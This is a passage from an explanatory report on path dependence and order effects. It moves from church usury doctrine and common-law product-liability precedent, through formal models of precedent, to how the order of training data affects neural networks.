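Noonan compared the two bans to suggest that the Church could revise its position on contraception as it had on usury. He thought the contraception rule had somewhat weaker authority behind it. Many laypeople rejected it in good faith, and social conditions had changed. But two years later Pope Paul VI reaffirmed the ban on contraception, which is a difficulty for Noonan's comparison. Changed conditions and lay resistance are evidently not enough to force a revision, although the two prohibitions differ in too many ways to tell whether a series of intermediate cases would have changed the outcome.

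Commerce and sequence may explain different parts of the outcome. The growth of trade is probably the main reason lending to merchants became acceptable, but it explains less well where the line between permitted and forbidden lending ended up. Bankers in Florence avoided public pawnbroking and high-interest loans to the poor but lent freely to businesses and governments, which is close to the line that Noonan's purposes would suggest. Under the doctrine of 1745, the test was whether the lender had a separate ground for compensation, not whether the borrower was poor. That test could be a result of the sequence, since theologians had accepted the grounds one by one. It could equally come from Gratian's definition, which would make it an effect of the starting point.

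A single history is not enough to separate these possibilities. New contracts appeared because commerce was changing, so the cases and the conditions for judging them changed together. Part of the sequence was unavoidable, since nobody could cite lawful insurance in defense of the triple contract until insurance was lawful. Historians can tell from a theologian's writings which earlier case he relied on and whether his argument would fail without it, but not whether he, or someone else the merchants consulted, would have found another argument for the same conclusion.

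## Liability for defective products: a line of common-law decisions

Casuists could ignore an earlier exception, but a common-law judge often has to follow an earlier decision even if she thinks it was wrong, so early verdicts should influence later ones more strongly in court than they did in moral theology. One much-studied line of cases concerns people hurt by defective products that they had not bought from the maker. *Reason and Precedent in the Law* traces these cases from an English carriage case of 1842 to MacPherson v Buick Motor Company, which New York's highest court decided in 1916. Over those 74 years, judges went from rejecting such people's claims to letting many of them sue.

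### Following, distinguishing and overruling

Most trials create no precedent, because the parties disagree only about what happened. A decision becomes a precedent when the court has to settle a dispute about the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that common-law judges treat such a decision as part of the law, not merely as good evidence of what the law is. Lower courts must follow the decisions of the courts above them, and most appeal courts must also follow their own, with some exceptions.

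A judgment's ratio decidendi, the ruling on the law that supports the result, binds later courts. Other remarks in the judgment, called obiter dicta, may persuade later judges but do not bind them. Judges rarely spell out the ratio, so later courts have to work out how general it is. In one British case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The judges held that the manufacturer could be liable to her even though she had no contract with him. That ruling might cover only drinks, everything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if carelessly made.

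A court can avoid following a precedent by distinguishing it, which means pointing to a relevant difference in the new case. Suppose a trustee wrongly gives away trust property, and a court orders the recipient, who paid nothing, to return it. In a later case the recipient has also paid nothing, but has taken on new obligations because he thought the property was his. The later court may let him keep it. Its new rule must keep every condition of the old one, add at least one more, and still give the same result in the first case. Formal models of precedent start from constraints like these.

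Overruling goes further and removes the earlier decision's authority, normally for past events as well as future ones. Only some courts have this power, and they usually require more than an ordinary mistake, such as a decision that was "plainly" wrong. Overruling changes the rule, but the result of the original case still binds the parties to it.

### From a mail coach to a Buick

Edward Levi, a law professor, analysed these cases in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). He argued that judges form a category by comparing cases, then use it to classify new ones until the comparisons stretch it so far that it breaks down. In these cases, the category was "inherently dangerous" things.

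In Winterbottom v Wright (1842), Wright had promised the Postmaster General to supply a mail coach and keep it in repair. The coach collapsed and injured its driver, Winterbottom. The judges rejected his claim because Wright had made no contract with him, and they feared endless lawsuits if outsiders to a contract could sue over it.

In 1851 another English court rejected the claim of a woman burned by an exploding lamp that her husband had bought. The judges remarked that they might have decided differently if the lamp had been dangerous in itself, like a loaded gun. The remark was not part of the ruling, but New York's highest court drew on it a year later in Thomas v Winchester. Winchester's business had labelled a jar of belladonna, a poison, as extract of dandelion. The jar passed through two druggists before Mrs Thomas took some of it and became seriously ill. The court distinguished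 Winterbottom's case because a false label on a poison puts lives in imminent danger. It added that a careless wagon builder would still not be liable to a stranger.

The same court then had to decide which other products were like poison.

| Year | Product | Could the injured stranger recover? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1852 | Mislabelled poison | Yes | Imminent danger to life, unlike a carriage |
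| 1870 | Flywheel of a saw | No | Not dangerous in the way that poison is |
| 1873 | Steam boiler | No | Risk too remote; the buyer had tested the boiler himself |
| 1882 | Scaffold 90 feet high | Yes | A trap for workmen if badly built |
| 1909 | Large coffee urn | Yes | Dangerous in ordinary use if badly made |
| 1916 | Car | Yes | Dangerous to life if badly made |

Poison is dangerous even when the manufacturer makes no mistake, but scaffolds, urns, flywheels, boilers and mail coaches are all dangerous mainly when badly built. By 1909, the category of dangerous products no longer gave a clear reason for treating scaffolds and urns differently from flywheels, boilers and mail coaches.

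In 1916 the court considered the case of Donald MacPherson, who had bought a Buick from a dealer and was hurt when the spokes of a wooden wheel crumbled. Buick argued that only things such as poisons, explosives and weapons counted as imminently dangerous. Judge Benjamin Cardozo replied that the scaffold and urn decisions might have extended the rule, but if so, "this court is committed to the extension". He then restated the rule to cover anything reasonably certain to endanger life if carelessly made. He confined the boiler decision to its special facts rather than overruling it. The chief judge dissented, and he had a reasonable case, since in 1852 the court had used a defective wagon as its example of a product whose maker was not liable.

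Several of these decisions plainly depended on earlier ones. The court in the poison case had to get around Winterbottom's case, which is probably why it created an exception for dangerous products instead of a general duty to take care. The flywheel claim failed because the court compared the flywheel with poison. If the scaffold and urn cases had come first, the comparison would have been much more favourable to the claim. Cardozo's remark about commitment also shows a court giving weight to extensions because it had already made them, whether or not it would have made them afresh.

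Even so, the earlier decisions did not force Cardozo's conclusion in MacPherson. In 1915 a federal appeals court considered a very similar accident, in which a wooden wheel on a Cadillac collapsed, and ruled for the manufacturer. When the case came back in 1919, after MacPherson, the court changed its mind. The order of the New York cases cannot explain the courts' initial disagreement, because both had the same cases in the same order.

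British law reached a similar rule in 1932, in the case of the snail, after its judges had considered a different series of products. They had read MacPherson, so this was not an independent test. But mass production was making more and more people dependent on manufacturers they never dealt with, and it is hard to believe that a different sequence of cases would have preserved the rule of 1842. The order more likely affected how long that rule lasted and who went without compensation in the meantime, such as the family of the man killed by a bursting flywheel in the 1870 saw case.

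### Hathaway's three kinds of path dependence

In *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway distinguishes three ways in which earlier decisions can shape later ones.

Under increasing returns, each step makes another step in the same direction easier or more likely. After 1852, a lawyer for an injured stranger could save effort by arguing that the product was like poison. A favourable precedent also encourages similar claims, which give the courts more chances to extend it.

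In evolutionary path dependence, law stays stable for long periods and then changes in short bursts, though the new law still develops out of the old. MacPherson looks like such a burst if we compare it only with the mail-coach case, but less so if we also consider the scaffold and urn cases.

Sequencing path dependence arises when the order in which a court considers the alternatives determines which one it adopts. Of the three kinds of path dependence, this is the closest to the claim about values, because the other two can occur even if order makes no difference. For example, twenty rulings for injured strangers may make the next such ruling easier whatever order they came in, which would be what Page calls "phat" dependence.

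### When the first vote decides the last

Frank Easterbrook, an American legal scholar and later a judge, argued in 1982 that sequencing can affect a court even if every judge reasons well and votes honestly. His argument relies on a paradox of majority voting, which we can illustrate with three possible rules on defective products:

- **A:** the maker is liable only to the buyer.
- **B:** the maker is also liable to strangers hurt by inherently dangerous products.
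- **C:** the maker is liable to anyone hurt by its careless work.

Judge 1 prefers A to B and B to C. Judge 2 prefers B to C and C to A. Judge 3 prefers C to A and A to B. Judge 3 puts the widest liability first and the narrowest second, perhaps because she thinks that a clear rule is best and that nobody can predict which products count as inherently dangerous. Easterbrook attributes a similar preference to judges who would accept almost any clear rule over a case-by-case balancing test.

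Two judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Suppose the lawyers in each case argue for only two rules, and precedent permanently eliminates the one that loses.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final rule | Eliminated rule that a majority prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C | B |
| B against C | B | B against A | A | C |
| C against A | C | C against B | B | A |

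The rule that was not argued in the first case wins in the end, so the outcome depends on what the first lawyers happened to argue. Each time, the court ends up with a rule that two of its three judges think is worse than one it has already rejected.

A judge who foresees this can get a better result by voting against her own view. If the first vote is between A and B, Judge 1's honest vote for A leads to C, which she likes least. If she votes for B instead, B wins and then beats C. She gets her second choice, but the law rests partly on a vote that did not express her opinion.

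The paradox disappears if Judge 3 ranks the rules C, B, A. B then beats both alternatives, so it wins in any order. How much the argument matters therefore depends on how often judges' rankings form a cycle. Easterbrook thinks this is likely when a case raises several questions at once, and when presidents appoint judges for their differing views. His examples are plausible, but they do not show how common cycles are. Nothing in the history of MacPherson suggests that the New York judges' rankings formed a cycle.

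Order can also matter without a cycle. Easterbrook imagines nine Supreme Court justices deciding whether a constitutional right of privacy prevents states from banning abortion, and whether it prevents them from banning certain sexual conduct between consenting adults. Three justices think it covers both, three think it covers neither, and three think it covers only abortion. If abortion comes first, six justices vote to protect it. The six who see no difference between the two issues (those who think the right covers both or neither) then extend the right to sexual conduct. If sexual conduct comes first, six justices refuse to protect it, and the six who see no difference later deny protection to abortion as well.

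The second case follows the first, as on the line of cases from 0 to 10. That result depends on the premise that the two cases are alike, which a court that took distinguishing seriously might not accept so readily.

### Do precedents tie judges down as they accumulate?

These arguments assume that precedent constrains judges. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared judges to novelists who take turns writing chapters of one book. Each chapter has to fit the earlier ones, so later authors have less freedom. In *Empirically Testing Dworkin's Chain Novel Theory*, Lindquist and Cross (2005) looked for this pattern in US federal appeals courts. They could not observe constraint directly, so they measured how well a judge's political ideology predicted her votes. If precedent constrains her, ideology should predict them less well.

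The researchers compared 284 cases of first impression, in which judges said no precedent settled the question, with 600 randomly selected cases. All the cases dated from 1984 to 1988, and they supplied 2,097 votes. The researchers used lawyers' descriptions to place most judges on a five-point ideological scale, and adjusted for factors such as region and the kind of litigant. Converted into odds, their estimates imply that one step towards the conservative end raised the odds of a conservative vote by about 13% in ordinary cases and 32% in cases of first impression.

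This suggests that precedent constrains judges somewhat. It also means that the choice of the first judges matters. These courts assign cases to randomly selected panels of three, and one panel normally cannot overrule another, so chance helps determine whose ideology influences the first decision. The random choice of judges is separate from the order of the cases, though it can have similar consequences.

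Lindquist and Cross then tested whether constraint grows as decisions accumulate. They chose an 1871 statute that lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights "under color of" state law. Litigants had rarely used it until a 1961 Supreme Court decision broadened the meaning of that phrase, so the researchers could follow the statute's interpretation almost from the beginning. They divided 939 votes in 350 cases from 1961 to 1990 into three periods.

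On Dworkin's account, ideology should have mattered less with each period. Its effect did not change significantly between the first two periods, and it appeared to grow in the third. One step on the scale raised the odds of a conservative vote by about 18% in 1961–75 and 55% in 1983–90. This increase is uncertain because the coefficient for the change, 0.274 with a standard error of 0.161, falls short of the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. The study is therefore better evidence that constraint did not grow steadily than that it shrank.

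Easy questions might have dropped out as courts settled them, leaving harder cases in which ideology had more influence. The estimate hardly changed when Lindquist and Cross accounted for five common types of case, but this only partly rules out that explanation. They also found that plaintiffs suing lawyers did better in the later periods, despite a run of early decisions against such plaintiffs. They suggest that a few clear precedents limit judges, but when there are many, judges can choose the ones they like. They acknowledge that judges appointed in the later years may have been more divided, and that a politically charged civil rights statute may not be typical.

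They conclude that precedent creates some relatively weak path dependence in law. Their evidence counts against the idea that early decisions inevitably lock in all later ones. It is less informative about the effect of sequence, because they did not compare courts that had decided the same cases in different orders. Two judges with identical politics could still reach different verdicts because they inherited different precedents.

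### Why keep an early decision?

Courts have reasons to keep a rule even if a better one would have emerged had the cases come in another order. People plan around the law. A boiler manufacturer in 1880 could set prices and buy insurance on the assumption that it would not have to compensate strangers, and a court that overruled the decision of 1873 could have made it liable for boilers it had already sold. Predictable rules also help people settle disputes without a trial. Following precedent also helps courts treat similar cases equally and gives judges less opportunity to impose their own preferences.

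American baseball shows how much weight reliance can have. In 1922 the US Supreme Court held that professional baseball fell outside federal antitrust law. It later refused the same exemption to boxing and football, and said in 1957 that it would have no doubt about applying antitrust law to baseball too if the question were new. In 1972 it kept baseball's exemption anyway, partly because the sport had relied on it for so long and Congress had left it in place. If football had come to court in 1922 and baseball in 1957, football might have been the exempt sport. The date of the first case mattered as well as its place in the sequence, because the law on interstate commerce had changed since 1922.

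Gillette (2000), in *The Path Dependence of the Law*, points out a less obvious drawback of precedent. Judges who can rely on an old decision have less need to justify their own, so they may not notice that conditions have changed. Hathaway argues that, other things being equal, courts should consider relaxing precedent where path dependence is especially harmful. She thinks this would also support some distinctions courts already make. Judges often say, for example, that they give less weight to their own constitutional precedents than to their interpretations of statutes. A legislature can correct a mistaken reading of a statute fairly easily, while correcting a constitutional ruling may require an amendment.

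Her proposal seems reasonable, but it requires judges to estimate which early decisions have been harmful. Reliance complicates this, because a bad rule may do more harm the longer it lasts, but more people will also have planned around it.

### How far overruling removes the effect

A court can end an early decision's influence by overruling it, but only if the court has enough authority and gets a suitable case. Such cases are rarer once a rule is settled, because people seldom pay to bring claims they expect to lose. Later decisions may also have built on the early one. A court that overrules one decision at a time then has the same problem as the reviewer who reopened cases 4 and 6 separately and found that each supported the other.

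In a voting cycle, if the three judges can revive any rule they have rejected, a majority will overrule C in favor of B, B in favor of A, and A in favor of C. The first case no longer determines the result permanently, but the rule in force depends on how many challenges have reached the court. Easterbrook accepted that courts which relax precedent will sometimes contradict themselves, but he preferred this to keeping a rule that most of the judges reject.

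Ignoring precedent creates a different problem in the privacy example. If the nine justices judge each case separately, they protect abortion but not sexual conduct, whichever case comes first, but six of the nine think this distinction makes no sense. Majority verdicts conflicted in the same way in List's three-member government.

The real Supreme Court reached roughly that combination in the 1970s. It protected abortion in 1973, and in 1976 it upheld a ruling that states could punish some private sexual conduct between consenting adults. It has since overruled itself on both, protecting such conduct in 2003 and withdrawing the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. The abortion precedent had stood for almost fifty years, and the Court overruled it only after new appointments had changed the majority.

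## Two formal models of how precedents constrain later decisions

A formal model of precedent simplifies what courts do, but unlike the history of the New York product cases, it lets us work through the same cases in any order.

### Precedents as a ranking of reasons

The philosopher John Horty developed one popular model, the reason model, from an earlier proposal by Grant Lamond. It describes each dispute as a set of factors, which are legally relevant facts that each favour the plaintiff or the defendant. A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side. A decided case consists of the factors present, the outcome, and the reason R that the court gave for that outcome.

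By deciding a case, a court ranks its reason above everything on the losing side. More exactly, the decision ranks a reason U below an opposing reason V if

- all the factors in U were present in the case and favoured the loser, and
- V contains every factor in R.

The second condition means that adding factors to a winning reason cannot weaken it. A set of decisions is inconsistent if it ranks U below V and V below U. A court may decide a new case in any way that keeps the whole set consistent.

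*Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) gives the example of an airline that refuses to let a passenger bring his pet crocodile on board. The passenger claims discrimination. His case is supported by the fact that the crocodile is restrained, on a leash or in a cage, and the airline's by the fact that it is a safety or hygiene risk. The court rules for the airline because of the risk, and so ranks the risk above the restraint. Later, another passenger wants to bring a dog that is also restrained and also a risk, but is her assistance animal. The court can rule for her on the ground that the dog is an assistance animal, a factor the first court never had to weigh, but not on the ground that it is restrained, because the first decision ranked restraint below risk.

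This is the practice of distinguishing, but no rule has changed. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty (2015) proves that two apparently different models of precedent are equivalent. He argues that courts are really building a shared ranking of reasons, one case at a time, rather than making and modifying rules.

### Two verdicts that cannot both stand

The following example was made up for this report, with factors borrowed from Mullins. Two passengers sue an airline for refusing to carry their dogs. The factors are:

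- p1, for the plaintiff: the dog is an assistance animal.
- d1, for the defendant: the dog is a safety or hygiene risk.
- d2, for the defendant: the passenger gave no advance notice.

Case X has all three factors. Case Y has only p1 and d1. Judged alone, X would go to the plaintiff because of p1, and Y would go to the defendant because of d1.

If X comes first, the court ranks p1 above d1 and d2, both separately and together. The defendant in Y can rely only on d1, and a ruling based on d1 would rank it above p1, contradicting the ranking from X. So the plaintiff must win Y too. If Y comes first, the court ranks d1 above p1. The plaintiff in X can rely only on p1, and a ruling based on p1 would contradict that ranking, so the defendant must win both cases.

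| Order | Verdict in X | Verdict in Y |
|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | plaintiff | plaintiff |
| Y, then X | defendant | defendant |
| Each judged alone | plaintiff | defendant |

The stand-alone verdicts are odd together because the airline loses the case in which it has more in its favor. A single careful judge would be unlikely to reach both verdicts, but X and Y may come before different judges, one of whom thinks an assistance animal outweighs almost any objection. Chance may then determine which judge's decision binds the other.

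In this model, order matters only when the stand-alone decisions conflict. If all of them, including the reasons given, are consistent with one another and with the older precedents, then any subset of them is consistent too, because leaving out a decision only removes rankings. A court that gives its stand-alone decision whenever precedent allows will therefore always be able to give it, and will end with the same set of decisions in every order. This closely resembles List's result about inconsistent dispositions.

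Arguing from the nearest decided case is more sensitive to order. On the line from 0 to 10, permitting case 4 is consistent with forbidding case 6, since a doctor may reasonably be free to withhold a little but not a lot. A court bound only by consistency would therefore have reached both verdicts in either order. Order mattered because the procedure required each case to be decided the same way as the nearest decided case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes precedent, which applies when two cases are the same in the relevant respects, from analogy, which applies when they are only similar. A court that treats similarity as binding will sometimes give up a verdict that was consistent with every earlier decision.

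### Saying more than the case requires

Order can also matter when the outcomes are compatible, if a court states its reason too broadly. Suppose the verdicts in the same two situations are swapped, so that Y, judged alone, would go to the plaintiff because of p1, and X, judged alone, would go to the defendant. These outcomes are compatible because the airline wins where it has the extra factor. But suppose the court in X, judging it alone, would give only the risk, d1, as its reason.

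If Y comes first, p1 ranks above d1. The court in X can then no longer rely on the risk alone, but it can rely on the risk and the lack of notice together, so the plaintiff still wins Y and the defendant still wins X. If X comes first, d1 ranks above p1, and the plaintiff in Y must lose. She could have won if the court in X had also cited the lack of notice.

A later court might help her by reading the decision in X more narrowly than the first court wrote it, as if it had always depended on the lack of notice. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation and gives the example of common employment, a doctrine that protected employers from claims by workers whom a fellow employee had injured. Before the doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords avoided applying it by confining earlier precedents to employees engaged in the same activity. Cardozo similarly confined the boiler decision to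 its special facts.

Mullins shows that if courts may always do this, the reason model collapses into a weaker one, the result model. In that model only the facts and outcomes of earlier cases count, and the reasons courts gave do not bind later courts. A court must follow a precedent only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won, meaning that it contains every factor that favoured the winner and no new factor that favours the loser. Case Y lacks factor d2, so it is weaker for the airline than X was, and the plaintiff can win it whichever case is decided first.

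Reinterpretation would not help in the original example. There the plaintiff won X with p1 as her only factor, so a later court cannot find a narrower reason for that decision. Unlimited reinterpretation therefore removes the order effects that come from broad reasons but not those that come from conflicting outcomes.

Horty does not accept this kind of reinterpretation as legitimate distinguishing, because he thinks it amounts to overruling by implication. Mullins also treats it as a limited kind of overruling, and looks for further restrictions that would keep the two models distinct in practice. Some freedom to reinterpret seems unavoidable, because the exact words of a ruling do not themselves bind later courts. How much the order of cases matters in a real legal system depends partly on how much judges use this freedom.

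### When the decisions already conflict

Horty's original rule assumes that the existing decisions are consistent. But courts make mistakes and overlook precedents, and once two decisions conflict, no new decision can make the whole set consistent. Taken literally, the rule would then forbid every ruling in every later case.

In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto (2022) develops Horty's suggested fix, which only requires a court to avoid adding a new inconsistency. She proves that a court then always has a permissible decision and never has a duty to rule for both sides. In her example, people who moved abroad ask to pay income tax in their new country. Mr A had a permanent job there but had stayed only one month, and he lost because of the short stay. Mrs B was in the same position but had also opened a bank account there, and she won because of the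 job. These decisions conflict over whether a one-month stay outweighs a permanent job.

Mr C then applies. He also had a job in the new country and spent one month there, but he owned a house in his home country. According to Canavotto, he must lose. Mr A's case counts against him, because it ranked the short stay above the job. Mrs B's case can't support him, because she won without a house at home counting against her. So conflicting precedents can still determine the outcome of a new case.

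Suppose that, in the original example of X and Y, the second court overlooks the first decision. The plaintiff then wins X and the defendant wins Y, whichever came first, so the order doesn't affect the outcomes. But the law now contains a contradiction. Under the repair, the next court to face the facts of Y can rule either way, because each ruling has one precedent for it and one against it. Where the numbers differ, Canavotto suggests preferring a decision that conflicts with fewer precedents than the alternative and has at least as many supporting it. That seems sensible if the precedents are independent, but if several courts were only following one early decision, counting them all would magnify its influence.

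Her rule depends only on which decisions exist, not on their dates or the courts that made them. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, 2024) adds dates and courts to the model. It also allows for decisions that do not bind, either because a higher authority has overruled them or because the court reached them in ignorance of the relevant law. Under certain conditions, rules about rank and date then settle which of two conflicting precedents a court should follow. A rule about dates would make order matter again, since swapping the order of two conflicting decisions would change which one prevails.

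Morello proposes a Bayesian version of the result model that weights each precedent by its estimated reliability, intended partly for AI agents that reason about norms. Bayesian updating gives the same result whatever the order of the evidence, but it would not remove an order effect that had already shaped the precedents.

### Precedents as points on an unknown path

In the reason model, a court's decision creates part of the ranking that binds later courts. Callander and Clark (2017), in *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World*, assume instead that every case has a correct outcome that judges have yet to discover.

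Their running example is police searches. Each possible search has a position p on a line, where similar searches are close together, and a legal outcome ψ(p), which measures how acceptable the search is. Judges should permit the search if ψ(p) is zero or more and exclude it otherwise. They could decide every case if they knew how ψ varied along the line, but they know its value at only a few points.

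Callander and Clark treat ψ as a Brownian motion, a jagged random path. The path slopes downwards at a steady rate on average, but also moves up and down unpredictably, and σ² measures how erratic it is. Searches with similar facts therefore tend to have similar outcomes, but a small change in the facts can occasionally reverse the verdict.

A higher court can hear one case at a time, at a cost. When it does, it learns the true outcome and announces it, and this becomes a precedent. Lower courts decide everything else by analogy. For a case p between two neighbouring precedents, l on the left and r on the right, their best estimate lies on the straight line joining the two outcomes:

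E[ψ(p)] = ψ(l) + (p − l)/(r − l) × (ψ(r) − ψ(l))

Suppose a precedent at 0 has outcome +3 and another at 10 has outcome −1. (The numbers in this example are the report's own.) For a search at 6, the estimate is 3 + 6/10 × (−4) = 0.6, so a lower court permits it. The estimate reaches zero at 7.5, and lower courts exclude everything beyond that point.

They will sometimes be wrong. The variance of the true outcome around the estimate is

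(p − l)(r − p)/(r − l) × σ²

which is largest halfway between the precedents. With σ² = 1, the variance at 6 is 2.4, and there is about a 35% chance that the true outcome is negative and the court should have excluded the search.

### Which case is most worth hearing?

Callander and Clark prove that the higher court's best choice lies strictly between the closest call and the most novel case, except in the unlikely event that the two coincide. With the numbers above, the closest call is the search at 7.5, where the two verdicts are equally likely to be right, and the most novel case is at 5, where the outcome is most uncertain. The best choice is at about 6.4.

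Their explanation is that mistakes matter more when the true outcome is far from zero, because wrongly permitting an outrageous search is worse than wrongly permitting a borderline one. At 7.5 a mistake is likely but probably not serious. At 5 the outcome could be far from the estimate, but the verdict is probably still right. The higher court also cares less about the case itself than about what its outcome shows about similar cases it will never have time to hear.

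So a court may have good reason to hear a case whose verdict it can largely predict, a practice that has often puzzled observers. When it moves beyond its outermost precedent, it should be bolder still and choose a case far enough out that it expects to reach the opposite verdict. With a single precedent at 0, an outcome of +3 and an average slope of −0.5, the estimate reaches zero at 6, and the best case to hear is somewhere past 6.

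### The choice of cases and the path of the law

Callander and Clark call the development of law in this model path dependent, because the best case to hear next depends on which cases the court has already heard and what it found. They find no regular pattern in the sequence. To see how the choice of case can matter, suppose that the true outcome is +1 at 6 and −1 at 3, and that the two original precedents remain.

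| Further cases heard | Searches that lower courts permit |
|---|---|
| None | up to 7.5 |
| 6 only | up to 8 |
| 3 only | up to 2.25 |
| 6, then 3 | up to 2.25, and from 4.5 to 8 |
| 3, then 6 | up to 2.25, and from 4.5 to 8 |

If the higher court hears only one of the two cases, lower courts will treat every search between 2.25 and 8 differently depending on which one it heard. The order has no effect if it hears both, because the higher court sees the true outcome at 6 whether or not it already knows the outcome at 3, and a lower court's estimate depends only on the precedents' locations and outcomes.

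In Page's terms, the law here depends on the set of past cases, not their order. Lower courts reason from the nearest precedents, much as in the example with cases 4 and 6, but their guesses never become precedents, so an early guess cannot affect a later one.

Sequence can still have a lasting effect indirectly, because the court doesn't hear every case. Each hearing has a cost, and as precedents accumulate, the benefit of another hearing eventually falls below that cost. Callander and Clark prove that the court is certain to stop eventually. It never resumes, because it learns nothing new after stopping. If it stops after one case in the example, the gap between 2.25 and 8 becomes permanent. Order also affects how people are treated before the court stops. If the court hears 6 before 3, lower courts permit a search at 4 until the second hearing and exclude an identical one afterwards.

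The table also illustrates their result about complexity, which they measure by the number of points where the verdict switches. This number never falls as precedents are added. A new precedent between a permitted case and a forbidden one moves the switching point but doesn't add another. A new precedent between two cases with the same verdict usually changes nothing, but occasionally it reveals an unexpected exception, as case 3 does once the court has permitted 6, and adds two switching points.

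That last claim is hard to reconcile with MacPherson, in which Cardozo replaced a confusing list of dangerous and harmless products with a single test. Callander and Clark say only that their model does not explain such simplifying decisions, and that extending it to find out what makes them possible would be worthwhile. The court in their model can reveal one more outcome, but it cannot redescribe the cases so that the old ones fit a simpler pattern.

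### What the two models leave out

The models differ on the effect of order largely because verdicts in Callander and Clark's model reveal correct answers, while verdicts in the reason model help to create the law. Many areas of law probably contain some questions whose answers courts can discover and others that courts settle only by deciding them. The dispute between an innocent buyer of stolen goods and the original owner fits the reason model better. A court deciding whether a new scanner intrudes on people's privacy more than an old one did may be closer to discovering an answer.

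Callander and Clark also assume that all judges have the same goals and the same threshold, so no judge in their model has a reason to evade a precedent. Their higher court never makes a mistake, and it ignores how today's choice affects what it may want to hear later. It can pick any case on the line, while a real court has to wait for someone to bring one. If judges had different goals or thresholds, or if the highest court's view of a case depended partly on its earlier decisions, the last two rows of the table might no longer match.

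The reason model represents disagreement more realistically, because its ranking can combine the priorities of judges who would have ranked the reasons differently. But it takes the factors in each case, and the side each one favours, as given. In its basic form it also leaves out the hierarchy of courts and treats each factor as simply present or absent, so a slight risk counts the same as a grave one. It determines which decisions are permissible but doesn't predict which of them a court will choose. The finding that order matters only when stand-alone decisions conflict holds for courts that always follow their own view when precedent allows it. A court that defers to earlier decisions more than precedent requires would be more sensitive to order.

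Neither basic model allows a settled question to be reopened. Horty's courts cannot overrule earlier decisions, and Callander and Clark's higher court has no reason to, since it was right the first time. But Callander and Clark suggest how a question that seemed closed might come back. In Maine, an ordinance of 1647 helped establish private ownership of beaches, and nineteenth-century courts largely settled what the ordinance allowed. Litigation resumed in the 1980s, when the state tried to secure public access to beaches in Wells. Going to the beach for leisure had become common since the earlier rulings, so the new disputes lay far from any existing precedent, but the courts still upheld the owners' rights.

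## Training a neural network on the same data in a different order

The courts in both formal models keep a public record of past decisions that new rulings must fit, but a neural network does not. It computes its answers from adjustable numbers called weights, of which a large language model has billions, and a training example affects later answers only by changing these weights. Any later example can change them again, so no example permanently fixes an answer. This rules out path dependence in the simplest cases, but not in general.

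Training relies on a loss, a number that is higher when the network's answer to an example is worse. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change in the weights would increase it fastest. A gradient step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

new w = w − η × ∇L(w)

In this formula, w stands for the weights, ∇L(w) for the gradient of the loss, and η for the step size. Training usually takes one step for each small batch of examples, and engineers normally shuffle the examples first. A curriculum instead presents them in a deliberate order, often from easy to hard. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, which creates order on a larger scale because one whole dataset follows another.

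### Two steps that do not commute

Suppose a network with a single weight w, which starts at 0, is trained on two examples with a step size of 0.5. Example A has the loss ½(w−1)², with gradient w−1 and a minimum at w = 1. Example B has the loss ½(w+1)², with gradient w+1 and a minimum at w = −1.

If A comes first, its gradient at 0 is −1, so the weight moves to 0.5. B's gradient there is 1.5, so the weight then moves to −0.25. If B comes first, the weight moves to −0.5 and then to +0.25. Each step covers half the distance to the value that suits the current example, just as Anna averaged her friends' opinions about the cinema, and the last example again has the most influence. For any step size η, the weight ends at −η² if A comes first and +η² if B does, so steps of 0.1 would leave a gap of 0.02.

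The steps fail to commute because B's gradient depends on where A's step left the weight. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, gives the standard approximation for networks of any size. After a step on A, the gradient for B is roughly

∇L_B(w) − η × H_B(w) × ∇L_A(w)

The first term is the gradient B would have had without A. The Hessian H_B measures how B's gradient changes with the weights, so the second term corrects for A having come first. If B comes first, the correction applies to A's gradient instead, and the two corrections generally differ.

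### One valley or many

Suppose the one-weight network trains on both examples repeatedly, in a random order on each pass. Each pass multiplies the weight by (1−η)², which pulls it towards 0, and then adds −η² if A came first or +η² if B did. If the step size η stays at 0.5, order always matters. The weight at the end of each pass settles at −⅓ if A always comes first and at +⅓ if B always does.

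If the steps shrink, however, the push from the order shrinks faster than the pull towards 0. The weight then ends at 0, where the combined loss is lowest, unless the steps shrink so fast that it stops moving before it gets there. Shuffling helps because pushes in opposite directions partly cancel. Order can still affect how long this takes, and *A Unified Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Data Permutations* (2025) measures the quality of an order by how quickly training converges under it.

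The guarantee depends on the combined loss having a single lowest point. The loss of a deep network can have many separate low points. Suppose that after one step each on A and B, the rest of training uses the loss ¼(w²−1)², which has equally low points at −1 and +1 and a ridge between them at 0. A weight at −0.25 moves to −1, and a weight at +0.25 moves to +1. Shrinking the steps now preserves the difference, because small steps can't cross the ridge. As with one-at-a-time review of cases 4 and 6, training can still change the weight but can't move it to the other low point.

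Some effects of order fade sooner. In *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of how training history affects later training, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) sort such effects partly by how long they last. Many training methods use momentum, a running average of recent gradients. If the average keeps 90% of its old value at each step, the influence of a given gradient halves about every seven steps; at 99.9%, halving takes about 700. The choice of valley, by contrast, can last for the rest of training. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also complain that researchers have no standard way to measure how much history matters, and they suggest swapping short stretches of data as one test.

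### When early learning blocks later learning

Writers on AI safety often use "path dependence" to mean how much a model's behaviour depends on any detail of its training, such as the random starting weights, the step size, the design of the network or the order of the data. Two models that differ because they started from different weights are path dependent in this sense, even if shuffling their data would have changed nothing.

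In one proposed mechanism, order matters because the first feature a network learns can keep it from learning another. Suppose a network could answer its training examples correctly by relying on either of two features (properties of the input that it can detect). Once it learns one, its loss on those examples falls almost to zero, and so does the gradient, which leaves little to push it towards the other. The network may then handle unfamiliar inputs differently than if it had learned the other feature first.

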